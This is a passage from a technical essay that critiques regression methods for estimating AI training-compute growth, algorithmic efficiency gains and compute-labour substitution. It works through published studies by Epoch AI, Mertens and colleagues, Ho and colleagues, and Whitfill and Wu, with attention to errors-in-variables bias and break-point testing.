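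The trend of training times growing 1.4x per year may not hold for the largest runs. Epoch AI's table lists training times for six models above 1e25 FLOP, released between March 2023 and February 2025. All six took between 89 and 104 days, with GPT-4 at 95 days and Grok 3, the latest, at 90. At 1.4x per year, GPT-4's 95 days would have grown to about 180 by Grok 3's release. Six models are too few to show that the trend has ended, particularly as developers have not disclosed the length of many recent runs. But if training times grew by 1.4x per year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would not reach 8.6 months until about spring 2028.

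## Regressions that use compute to explain performance or research inputs

Researchers also use training compute as an explanatory variable, to explain how well models perform or how AI companies combine computing power with staff. Errors in the compute estimates distort the results more in these regressions than in those where compute is the outcome. The quantity of interest is also often a ratio of two coefficients, which is harder to estimate than a single slope.

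### Compute-equivalent gains

A simple performance regression is

P = a + k·log10(C) + g·t + error

P is a model's performance on some scale, C is its training compute and t is its release date. k is the improvement that comes with ten times as much compute at a fixed date, and g is the yearly improvement at fixed compute. Researchers usually attribute g to better algorithms and data, but it includes anything that improves over time and is not counted in C.

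Dividing by k turns an improvement in performance into an amount of compute. Suppose models from a later period perform better by δ than earlier models with the same compute. An earlier developer could have matched them by multiplying its compute by M, where

k·log10(M·C) = k·log10(C) + δ

The terms in C cancel, which leaves

M = 10^(δ/k)

M is the compute-equivalent gain. For a steady trend, δ is g for each year, so M is 10^(g/k) per year.

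Errors in both coefficients affect M, and the exponent magnifies them. If δ is exactly 0.3 and k is 0.3, the gain is 10x. If k is really 0.2, the gain is 32x, and if k is 0.4, it is 5.6x. To a first approximation, with R = δ/k,

variance of log10(M) = [var(δ) + R²·var(k) − 2R·cov(δ, k)] / k²

The covariance matters because compute and release date rise together. If every model sat exactly on a compute trend of s OOM per year, the regression could not separate k from g at all. It could measure only the total yearly improvement, p = k·s + g, so the estimated rate of progress would be

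g/k = p/k − s

If models fell exactly on the trend, every value of k would fit the data equally well, and each would imply a different rate. Real models scatter around the trend, and the regression uses that scatter, such as small models released late, to estimate k. When there is little scatter, variance inflation makes both coefficients uncertain, and their errors tend to go in opposite directions. If k is too low and g is too high, both errors raise the estimated gain.

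### Errors in estimated compute

Errors in compute estimates that scatter evenly around the true values do not bias a compute trend, but they pull the coefficient on compute towards zero when compute is an explanatory variable. For example, two models with the same true compute may have estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The models will tend to perform equally well, so in the data ten times the compute appears to make no difference.

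If the errors are unrelated to true compute, release date and performance, the estimated coefficient is on average about λ·k, where

λ = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of estimated log compute around its trend)

The regression then credits release date with the growth in performance that it no longer credits to compute. The estimated yearly gain, in OOM, becomes

(g/k)/λ + s·(1 − λ)/λ

Both terms raise the estimated efficiency gain when λ is below 1. Epoch AI's accuracy grades for compute estimates give a rough idea of how much. A "Likely" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10, which implies a typical error of about 0.6 OOM if errors are normal. If every compute estimate were of that quality, compute grew by 5x per year and the true efficiency gain were 3x per year, the regression would give about 4x with the scatter in Epoch AI's 2024 sample of all notable models.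 With the much smaller scatter among its top-10 frontier models, the result would be about 45x, because half the remaining variation in compute would be error. If all the frontier estimates were of "Confident" quality, the result would fall to about 4x.

Doubling every compute estimate leaves k and g unchanged, but an error that drifts with release date biases g. Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores can bias k upwards, because their errors are correlated with the performance being explained.

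### Period and developer effects in 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, applies this method to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The outcome is each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Mertens and colleagues corrected the scores for random guessing and converted them to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which rise roughly linearly with log compute. The regression has separate intercepts for three periods, ten major developers, and the other developers grouped by size. The standard errors allow for correlation among models from the same developer.

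The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025). Mertens and colleagues report the 7.5x figure. The other gains and all the intervals are calculated from their published coefficients and standard errors, assuming the errors in the two coefficients are independent.

| Sample | Models | Compute coefficient (standard error) | Last-period effect (standard error) | Gain | Rough 95% interval |
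|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5x | 2.2x to 25x |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2x | 0.7x to 7x |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7x | 0.2x to 12x |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51x | 2x to 1,300x |

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so 7.5x corresponds to roughly 3.5x per year. But all the measured progress came between the first and middle periods, since the effect for the middle period, 0.702, is slightly higher than the effect for the last.

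The last-period effect is 1.3 standard errors from zero for major developers as a group and about half a standard error from zero for their smaller models. Neither result is clear evidence of shared progress, but the intervals extend to about 7x and 12x, so neither rules out a large gain.

The estimated gains of 51x for larger models and 1.7x for smaller ones differ by only about 1.8 standard errors on the log scale. Much of the difference comes from dividing the larger models' period effect by their low compute coefficient. Dividing it by the coefficient for all major developers, 0.885, would give a gain of 8x. The coefficient for larger models could be low because extra compute adds less at high levels of compute. Errors in the compute data would also lower it, because splitting the sample at the median leaves less true variation in compute, and outsiders have to guess the compute of large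 proprietary models.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. If the errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated, as they usually are when compute and date rise together, the intervals should be wider. The regression for smaller models also has only seven developers, which is few for clustered standard errors. Many of the 809 models share a base model, so they are not all separate training runs. Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models and applied them to the 770 leaderboard models built on them. When several small developers adapt the same base model, clustering by developer does not account for what their models share.

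#### DeepSeek's change of sign

DeepSeek's coefficient is 0.28 in the regression on all models and −1.16 in the regression on major developers. Each coefficient measures a developer's gap from the group that the regression leaves out, which is small developers in the first regression and Nvidia in the second. The note under the table still lists small developers as the baseline for the second regression, although it contains none.

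Nvidia's coefficient in the first regression is 1.41, so DeepSeek's gap from Nvidia is 0.28 − 1.41 = −1.13, almost the same as in the second. These coefficients imply that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and that Nvidia is about 27 times as compute-efficient as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's coefficient is positive again among larger models, at 2.43. The other developers' coefficients in that column are all between 2.0 and 2.8, so the high values mostly reflect how poorly Nvidia's larger models scored for their compute.

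An error in the compute estimate may also explain part of DeepSeek's low efficiency. Mertens and colleagues put its V3 model at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's figure for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and they probably calculated its compute from all of its parameters instead of only the active ones. A correction of that size would raise V3's estimated performance for its compute by about 0.95 in log-odds.

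#### Robustness tests

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways:

- **Without the most speculative compute figures.** They dropped 16 models whose parameter and token counts came from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The general pattern stayed the same.
- **With another benchmark.** On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress was 11x instead of 7.5x.
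- **With other transformations of the scores.** Two asymmetric versions of the log-odds curve gave similar results.
- **With other time variables.** They tried an intercept for each quarter and a quadratic trend in months. Developer effects and the shares of explained variation hardly changed, but they do not report what happened to the 7.5x.
- **With a compute coefficient that can change.** The coefficient was 0.642 in the first period and higher by 0.160 in the last, with a standard error of 0.193 for the change.

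The last test found no significant change, but it could easily have missed one. A 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.22 to 0.54, so the coefficient could have fallen by a third or risen by more than 80%. If the coefficient did change, the gain depends on how much compute the models used, so no single M describes it.

Leaving out the speculative figures has a larger effect on another of the paper's results, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That result compares Llama 2-70B with GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues put at 4e27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4. Compute rises 5,000-fold over this comparison, which also starts from a low point. The rise would be 200-fold if it started from GPT-4, which came out in the same period as Llama 2-70B and used about 2e25 FLOP. Without the speculative figures, the comparison ends with DeepSeek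 V3, and the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 1.5 in log-odds, while the contribution of shared progress stays at 0.7.

### Earlier estimates and the choice of specification

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses an older set of about 230 language models, from 2012 to 2023, with results on standard tests of next-word prediction. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months (90% interval of about 2 to 22 months), or fell by 2.8x per year.

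Instead of total compute, their regression uses the number of parameters N and training tokens D separately:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−α′·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β′·t)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Each term falls as the model or its dataset grows, and also over time at fixed size. As before, the rate of progress is the ratio of a time effect to a scale effect. The amount of data needed to reach a given loss halves every (β/β′)·ln 2 years, and the same formula with α and α′ gives the halving time for parameters. Adding the rates for data and parameters gives the rate for compute.

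Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 specifications by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out one model and predicts its loss from the others. Their preferred specification gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates across specifications gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They chose the preferred specification because it predicted almost as well as the best one with two fewer parameters, and because it gave a single rate of progress for all the benchmarks.

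The pooled interval is the better guide to uncertainty because cross-validation could not determine which specification was right. Specifications in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted nearly as well but describe a different kind of progress. Scale and time also rose together, so predictive accuracy cannot determine how much each contributed to an improvement. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

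Later work often quotes a narrower interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same interval as roughly 2–6x per year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho instead lists 1.5x to 64x per year and explains that a recalculation on updated data widened the original interval. The 2–6x range therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

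### One dataset and three compute coefficients

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), shows how much depends on k. It combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models, then estimated the effect of compute on capability in several ways.

Their main method estimates k only from models that share a training recipe, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. Algorithms and data are the same within such a family, so gains from better methods can't be mistaken for an effect of compute. With the average k from three Llama families, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 6x per year, but estimates range from 1x to 50x. An ordinary least-squares regression on compute and release date gives about 20x, and estimating k from all models without including release date gives 2.7x.

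The table shows k converted to capability units per tenfold increase in compute. The value for the regression with release date follows from its published time effect and gain.

| How the study estimated k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval or range | Gain from p/k − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, without release date | 0.51 | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x | 2.4x |
| Within Llama families | 0.39 | 6x | 1x to 50x | 5.3x |
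| All models, with release date | 0.28 | 20x | 7x to 40x | 17x |

The last column uses the formula for models that lie exactly on a trend, assuming that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units per year, as the study found, and that frontier compute grew by 5x per year. Its values are close to all three results, so differences in k explain almost all of the disagreement.

The 2.7x is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so leaving out release date attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. Errors in compute would make the 20x too high, but a value that high is still possible. The Llama 3.1 family alone also gives about 20x, and Meta disclosed enough about those models to make their compute figures fairly reliable. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They treat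 the least-squares estimate as a check on the main one, and the two are broadly consistent. The intervals are so wide that this agreement only weakly supports either figure.

Another approach avoids k by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line at each capability level and averages the slopes with subjective weights, which gives about 60x per year. Because compute is the outcome variable, random errors in compute estimates do not shrink a coefficient. But models whose compute is underestimated are more likely to set records, and records tend to become more extreme as the number of models grows. The method also measures how little compute developers need to catch up with existing models, which may differ from how efficiently they can build a new frontier model.

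### When efficiency depends on compute

So far, the regression has assumed that all models from the same date are equally efficient, apart from chance and any developer effects. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) treats a failure of this assumption as an omitted-variable problem. Suppose that, among models released at the same time, better methods add π to performance for every extra OOM of compute. The regression then estimates k + π instead of k and g − π·s instead of g, so the estimated gain is

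(g − π·s) / (k + π)

If k = 0.4, g = 0.2 and s = 0.7, the true gain is 3.2x per year. If the developers with the most compute also have better methods and π is 0.1, the regression estimate is 1.8x. If small models are more efficient, perhaps because they are trained on the outputs of larger ones, and π is −0.1, the estimate is 7.9x.

The direction is hard to know in advance. Developer effects remove lasting differences between companies, but Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, concedes in the Epoch AI essay that the study's growth rate might be up to nine times too high. On a log scale, one-ninth of 3x per year is about 1.1x per year.

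The gain from one algorithm can also grow with compute. If performance is a₁ + k₁·log10(C) with an old algorithm and a₂ + k₂·log10(C) with a new one, matching a new model with the old algorithm requires M times its compute, where

log10(M) = (a₂ − a₁)/k₁ + (k₂/k₁ − 1)·log10(C)

When k₂ is larger than k₁, M rises with C. A developer that adopts the new algorithm once and then keeps scaling will appear to become more efficient every year, and in a regression with a time trend, this will look like continuing algorithmic progress.

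Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Several other innovations gave a combined gain of less than 10x, which did not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. On a log scale, 88% of this came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

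*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these results as conclusive evidence against a constant multiplier. They are not conclusive for the gains at today's scale, because the largest models in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The paper offers another explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, compute growth influenced which methods researchers developed, and a regression could not treat compute growth and new methods as separate causes.

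### Fixed ratios of tokens to parameters

Splitting compute into parameters and tokens, as the 2024 study did, creates another collinearity problem. Many developers scale the two together, for example at about 20 tokens per parameter. If D = r·N for every model and the two exponents are equal, the scaling law simplifies to

A·N^(−α) + B·(r·N)^(−α) = (A + B·r^(−α))·N^(−α)

The data then determine only the sum A + B·r^(−α). A large A with a small B fits exactly as well as the reverse.

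In practice the exponents are close but not equal. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the gap between them shrinks, the confidence interval for A widens relative to the interval for the combined coefficient, at least in proportion to 1/gap. In Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law, the exponents are about 0.34 and 0.28. With this gap, the interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient, according to the paper's calculation on a grid of small models.

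A regression that fits its own training data better can predict new models less well. Kricheli and colleagues trained models with 5 to 77 million parameters under two designs. One used 12 fixed token-parameter ratios between 1 and 5, and the other varied parameters and tokens separately. The fixed-ratio design gave a better fit to its own training data (average R² of 0.985 against 0.953) but a worse fit to new models (0.837 against 0.932). When they reanalysed ten public collections of training runs, designs with more varied ratios did better in only about half of the comparisons, so the practical benefit is less certain for larger models.

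The 2024 study of algorithmic progress seems to have had the same problem. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho recalls that most of the measured progress appeared to come from using data more efficiently, but that small changes to the fitting procedure could make it appear to come from using parameters more efficiently instead. The combined rate for compute was much more stable. A regression on total compute, like the one by Mertens and colleagues, avoids the problem by estimating only the combined effect.

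### Compute and staff in AI research

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether AI companies can replace computing power for experiments with more research labour. If so, AI systems that do research could speed up progress even without more chips. Otherwise, a shortage of compute would limit how much the extra labour helps.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

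#### Deriving the two equations

The first model combines research compute K and staff H into research effort F:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. A company that minimises its costs spends until an extra dollar of compute adds as much to research as an extra dollar of wages. With r as the price of compute and w as the wage, this means

γ·K^(−1/σ) / r = (1 − γ)·H^(−1/σ) / w

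Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the first regression:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. If T is training compute, the number of such experiments is E = x·K/T, where x allows for learning from smaller experiments. Each one costs r·T/x. Using E in place of K, and this cost in place of r, gives

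ln(E/H) = σ·ln(w·x / (r·T)) + constant

Since ln(E) = ln(K) + ln(x) − ln(T), this becomes

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln(T) + constant

The two regressions differ only in whether they include log training compute.

#### The reversal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, with and without training compute. They used 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with a separate intercept for each firm. (The years they list for the four firms add up to only 25.) Without training compute, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. With training compute, σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so compute and labour are almost perfect complements.

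The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Standard errors clustered by firm are 0.34 and 0.18, although four firms are too few for these to be reliable. Whitfill and Wu also give larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, from a Monte Carlo simulation. Even with those, one estimate is clearly above 1 and the other is clearly below it.

The data on research compute are a more serious problem. Companies do not publish it, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They set K to T/3 for every firm and year. The outcome in both regressions is therefore

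ln(K/H) = ln(T) − ln(3) − ln(H)

In the second regression, ln(T) is on both sides of the equation. Let c be its coefficient on the right. Subtracting ln(T) from both sides gives

−ln(H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (c − 1)·ln(T) + constant

Least squares gives the same estimate of σ for this equation, because subtracting an included variable from the outcome changes only that variable's coefficient. The second regression therefore contains no information about research compute. The −0.10 means that, within a firm and at a given level of training compute, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with about 0.1% *more* staff. The higher R², 0.98 instead of 0.86, overstates the improvement in fit, because part of the outcome is also an explanatory variable.

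The omitted-variable formula explains the size of the reversal. Under this formula, the drop of 2.69 equals c times the slope of log training compute on ln(w/r). The theory requires c to be 1 − σ, or 1.10, which would make that slope about 2.4. The two variables rose together because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade while companies trained much larger models.

#### What the reversal can show

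Whitfill and Wu reason that adding training compute, T, should not change the coefficient on relative prices if the first model is correct. That would be a fair test with accurate, separate data on research compute, but here noise in T alone could produce a reversal. They measure T as the total compute of the models a firm released that year, and they repeat the previous year's figure if it released no major model, so T can be far from what the firm actually used. Errors in T enter both sides of the second regression and push c towards 1. With c near 1, the estimate of σ is close to minus the slope of log staff on ln(w/r). The estimate is then negative if firms hired more people as compute became cheaper, whatever the true elasticity.

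The first estimate, 2.58, is also unreliable and may be far too high. It relates training compute per employee to relative prices, and both have strong trends. Companies also scaled up because larger models had become more useful and investors gave them more money, but the regression attributes that growth to cheaper compute. The −0.10 estimate may provide little evidence about substitution.

The robustness checks give further reason for doubt about the first estimate:

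| Check | Observations | Without training compute | With training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. But with the other compute prices, the first estimate falls below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements. In the data from 2020 onwards, it is less than one standard error above 1. The instrument in the last row uses only the variation in relative prices that local wages predict. This can help if some other factor drives both prices and research inputs, but it leaves ln(T) on both sides of the second regression. Every check in the table still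 assumes that research compute is a third of training compute.

Whitfill and Wu call this assumption a significant limitation. They warn that if the true ratio changed a lot over time, both estimates could be wrong and the second "could be badly wrong", because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They add that it is not obvious which model is correct, and that their data are unreliable and cover only four firms. Separate figures for research compute, by firm and year, would at least allow the second regression to test the theory behind it.

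## Testing for a change in the growth rate

A straight-line fit assumes that compute grew at one rate. Analysts can test this by adding time terms that let the rate change, then checking whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the rate changes. If training compute for the largest models keeps growing 5x per year until 2030, it will rise about 3,000-fold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Growth of 2.5x per year would give only about a 100-fold rise over the same five years.

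### Four shapes for the trend

The basic regression has a constant slope b:

log10(C) = a + b·t + error

A kinked trend bends once, at a break date τ:

log10(C) = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

The added term is zero until τ and then rises by one each year, so the slope changes from b to b + d. If b is 0.9 and d is −0.3, growth falls from 7.9x to 4.0x per year.

A discontinuous trend can also jump at the break:

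log10(C) = a + b·t + j·S + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

S is 0 before τ and 1 afterwards, and j is the size of the jump in OOM. This regression gives the same lines as fitting the data before and after τ separately.

Hyperbolic growth speeds up smoothly and has no break date. A common form is

log10(C) = a − m·log10(T − t) + error

T is a future date at which the curve becomes infinite. The slope doubles each time the time left before T halves, so if compute grows 4x per year ten years before T, it grows 16x per year five years before. The curve can describe a trend that has been accelerating for a long time, even though nobody expects compute to become infinite.

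Least squares cannot directly estimate τ, the date when the growth rate changes, so the analyst tries many dates, fits the other coefficients for each one and keeps the date that gives the best fit.

### BIC and cross-validation

A kinked or discontinuous trend always fits at least as well as a straight line, because it includes the straight line as a special case. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore charges for each extra parameter:

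BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of systems and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. With normally distributed errors, the difference between two models depends only on their sums of squared errors (SSE):

BIC difference = extra parameters × ln(n) − n × ln(SSE of simple model / SSE of alternative)

A positive difference favours the simple model.

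In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared a kinked trend with a straight line on 333 notable models. The published scores and p-value imply that the kink reduced the squared error by about 3.3%, a gain of 333 × ln(1.034) ≈ 11.2 points. They also imply a penalty of 3 × ln(333) ≈ 17.4 points for three extra parameters. The straight line therefore scored better by 17.4 − 11.2 = 6.2 points.

The kinked equation adds only two parameters, d and τ, to the simple one. With a penalty for two, the BIC difference would be 0.4. As a rough rule, a BIC difference of x corresponds to odds of e^(x/2), so the odds against a kink would fall from about 22 to 1 to almost even. The result therefore depends on the choice of penalty, though the heavier one is defensible because a search over many dates gives the model more freedom than one ordinary coefficient does.

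Cross-validation can compare models without counting their parameters. Epoch AI split the systems into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and measured its squared error on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been left out once. A model that has fitted noise will usually predict the left-out systems worse. But when the split is random, a model tested on a system from 2021 has already been fitted to systems from 2020 and 2022, so its score is only weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

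### Notable models and the interval up to 107,494x

None of the alternatives reliably beats simple growth for notable models:

| Trend | BIC minus simple trend's | Share of resamples with lower BIC than simple | Cross-validation error | Recent growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | – | 3.27 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Kinked | 6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.6x (3.9x to 107,494x) |
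| Discontinuous | 9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.6x (2.4x to 162 million x) |
| Hyperbolic | 2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | not constant |

The shares of 42% and 46% probably overstate the evidence for a break, because each resample repeats some systems, which makes chance patterns look better supported. Even so, Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. The best-fitting kink is in December 2018, but the interval for that date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, most of the period.

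That range of dates explains the absurdly high upper limits. Epoch AI chose the break again in each of 1,000 resamples and required only ten systems on each side. A break in October 2023 leaves seven months of data after it, and notable systems scatter by about 1.8 OOM around the trend. With ten systems spread evenly over those seven months, the slope after a kink would have a standard error of about 1.6 OOM per year. An error of that size would multiply or divide the estimated annual growth factor by 40. If the line can also jump at the break, the standard error is nearly twice as large. The slope for the whole period has a standard error of about 0.03 OOM per year.

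Over seven months, growth of 107,494x per year raises the line by only 2.9 OOM, and two notable systems released in the same week can differ by that much. The search also tends to pick dates after which the remaining systems happen to rise or fall steeply. The upper limit therefore reflects how short the last segment is and provides almost no evidence about how fast compute was growing.

Fixing the window in advance makes the estimate much less uncertain. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval is still too wide to distinguish a slowdown from an acceleration.

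### The slowdown around 2018

The evidence for a break is much stronger among frontier models, defined here as those in the top 10 at release. Fits with either kind of break had a lower BIC than simple growth in every resample, with or without the AlphaGo outliers. Hyperbolic growth fitted far worse than a straight line.

| Sample and trend | BIC minus simple trend's | Cross-validation error (simple trend) | Growth after break (90% interval) | Break date (interval) |
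|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo, kinked | −37.9 | 0.63 (0.74) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| With AlphaGo, discontinuous | −44.2 | 0.60 (0.74) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |
| Without AlphaGo, kinked | −20.9 | 0.51 (0.53) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Without AlphaGo, discontinuous | −19.2 | 0.54 (0.53) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |

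The size of the slowdown depends on the type of break. After a kink, the new line has to start where the old one ended, so high points just before the break make the later slope flatter. A discontinuous trend can drop to a lower level and then rise faster. Without the AlphaGo systems, the discontinuous trend has a later growth rate of 4.8x, and the interval around it includes 5.3x, the rate for a single line through the whole period. Some of what looks like slower growth could therefore be a one-time drop in level.

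Cross-validation also supports a change in the growth rate less strongly than the BIC scores do. Without the AlphaGo systems, a kink reduces the prediction error by only about 4%, and a discontinuity slightly increases it. Epoch AI prefers the kinked trend without AlphaGo but is not confident in it. It suggests that developers could scale early deep-learning experiments quickly because these were small compared with the hardware available, and that growth slowed beyond about 1e22 FLOP because developers then needed large dedicated clusters.

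### Rules for choosing between shapes

BIC and cross-validation can give conflicting results. For Google DeepMind's largest models, adding a discontinuity lowered BIC by 34 points but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50. The straight line, which Epoch AI kept, gave a growth rate of 4.9x. The rate after the break was 3.5x with a kink and 5.2x with a discontinuity, so whether growth appeared to have slowed or sped up depended on the fit.

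By the time of its 2025 comparison of Chinese and other language models, Epoch AI had a rule for such cases:

1. For each shape, find the monthly break date with the lowest BIC, leaving at least ten models in each segment. Reject downward jumps, because they are implausible at the frontier.
2. Choose the shape with the lowest BIC.
3. If the BIC scores differ by less than 2, choose the shape with the lowest cross-validation error instead.
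4. If those errors differ by less than 5%, choose the shape with the fewest parameters.

The last two steps changed both results. For Chinese models, selecting by BIC alone would have replaced the kink in October 2021 with a jump in April 2021, and estimated later growth would have been 3.5x per year instead of 2.9x. For the other models, it would have replaced the straight line at 4.8x per year with a kink in December 2019 followed by 4.3x growth. BIC favored these alternatives by less than 2 points, or odds of less than about 2.7 to 1, so preferring simpler shapes is reasonable, but both results depend on that preference.

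The result also depends on the minimum segment length, which Epoch AI calls "somewhat arbitrary". With a minimum of five models per segment instead of ten, the full rule selects a kink in late 2019 for the non-Chinese models, and later growth falls from 4.8x to 4.4x.

### Correcting for the search

An ordinary test for a break, such as the Chow test, assumes that the analyst knew the date beforehand. With two separate lines, its statistic is

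F = [(SSE of one line − SSE of two lines) / 2] / [SSE of two lines / (n − 4)]

When a trend has no break, testing a single date at the 5% level gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing ten independent dates and reporting the most significant result raises that chance to 40%. A real search raises it less, because neighbouring dates share most of their data, but the increase is still substantial.

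A supremum test compares the largest statistic from the search with the distribution of largest statistics when there is no break. The econometrician Donald Andrews published critical values in 1993. For a change in one coefficient, with the search limited to the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% threshold is nearly 9 instead of the usual 3.84. These values assume that the variables have no trend, but calendar time has one, so simulation is safer. The analyst generates many datasets from the single fitted line, runs the whole search on each, and counts how often the largest statistic exceeds the one from the real data.

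*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. A model that reaches the same score as the best human expert with half the compute has a compute multiplier of 2x. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in the trend across 17 frontier models, testing every release date with at least three models on each side. They then repeated the search on 3,000 series simulated without a break.

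The largest F was 26.5, for a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and fewer than 0.1% of the simulated series produced an F that large. For a second measure, which compares final scores regardless of compute, the largest F was 7.2. An ordinary F-test, which treats the break date as fixed, would have given a p-value of about 0.008 and supported a confident claim of acceleration. The simulation gave a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line for this measure.

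They also chose the break again in every bootstrap draw when calculating intervals. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since the break, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Holding the break date fixed narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months. Most of the difference is at the fast end, where the upper limit on yearly growth is about 37x with a fixed date and 133x when the break is chosen again in each draw. Only 48% of the draws put the break at GPT-5.2, and later breaks leave fewer models for estimating the slope after the break.

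Epoch AI used an ordinary chi-squared test after searching for the break date. Counting extra parameters for the break date corrects for that search only roughly. For frontier models, the p-values are all below 2e-7, so they would probably remain significant under a better correction. A full simulation would also have to apply the top-10 rule to each simulated dataset, because uneven growth in the number of releases could change the slope of the frontier trend even if the compute used by typical systems kept growing at the same rate.

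### Has frontier growth slowed since 2024?

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another 100-fold increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2e27 FLOP.

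A training run of 2e27 FLOP was hardly feasible. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If all of them had been Nvidia H100s running at 30% utilisation, the run would have taken more than five months, with no chips left to serve customers or run experiments.

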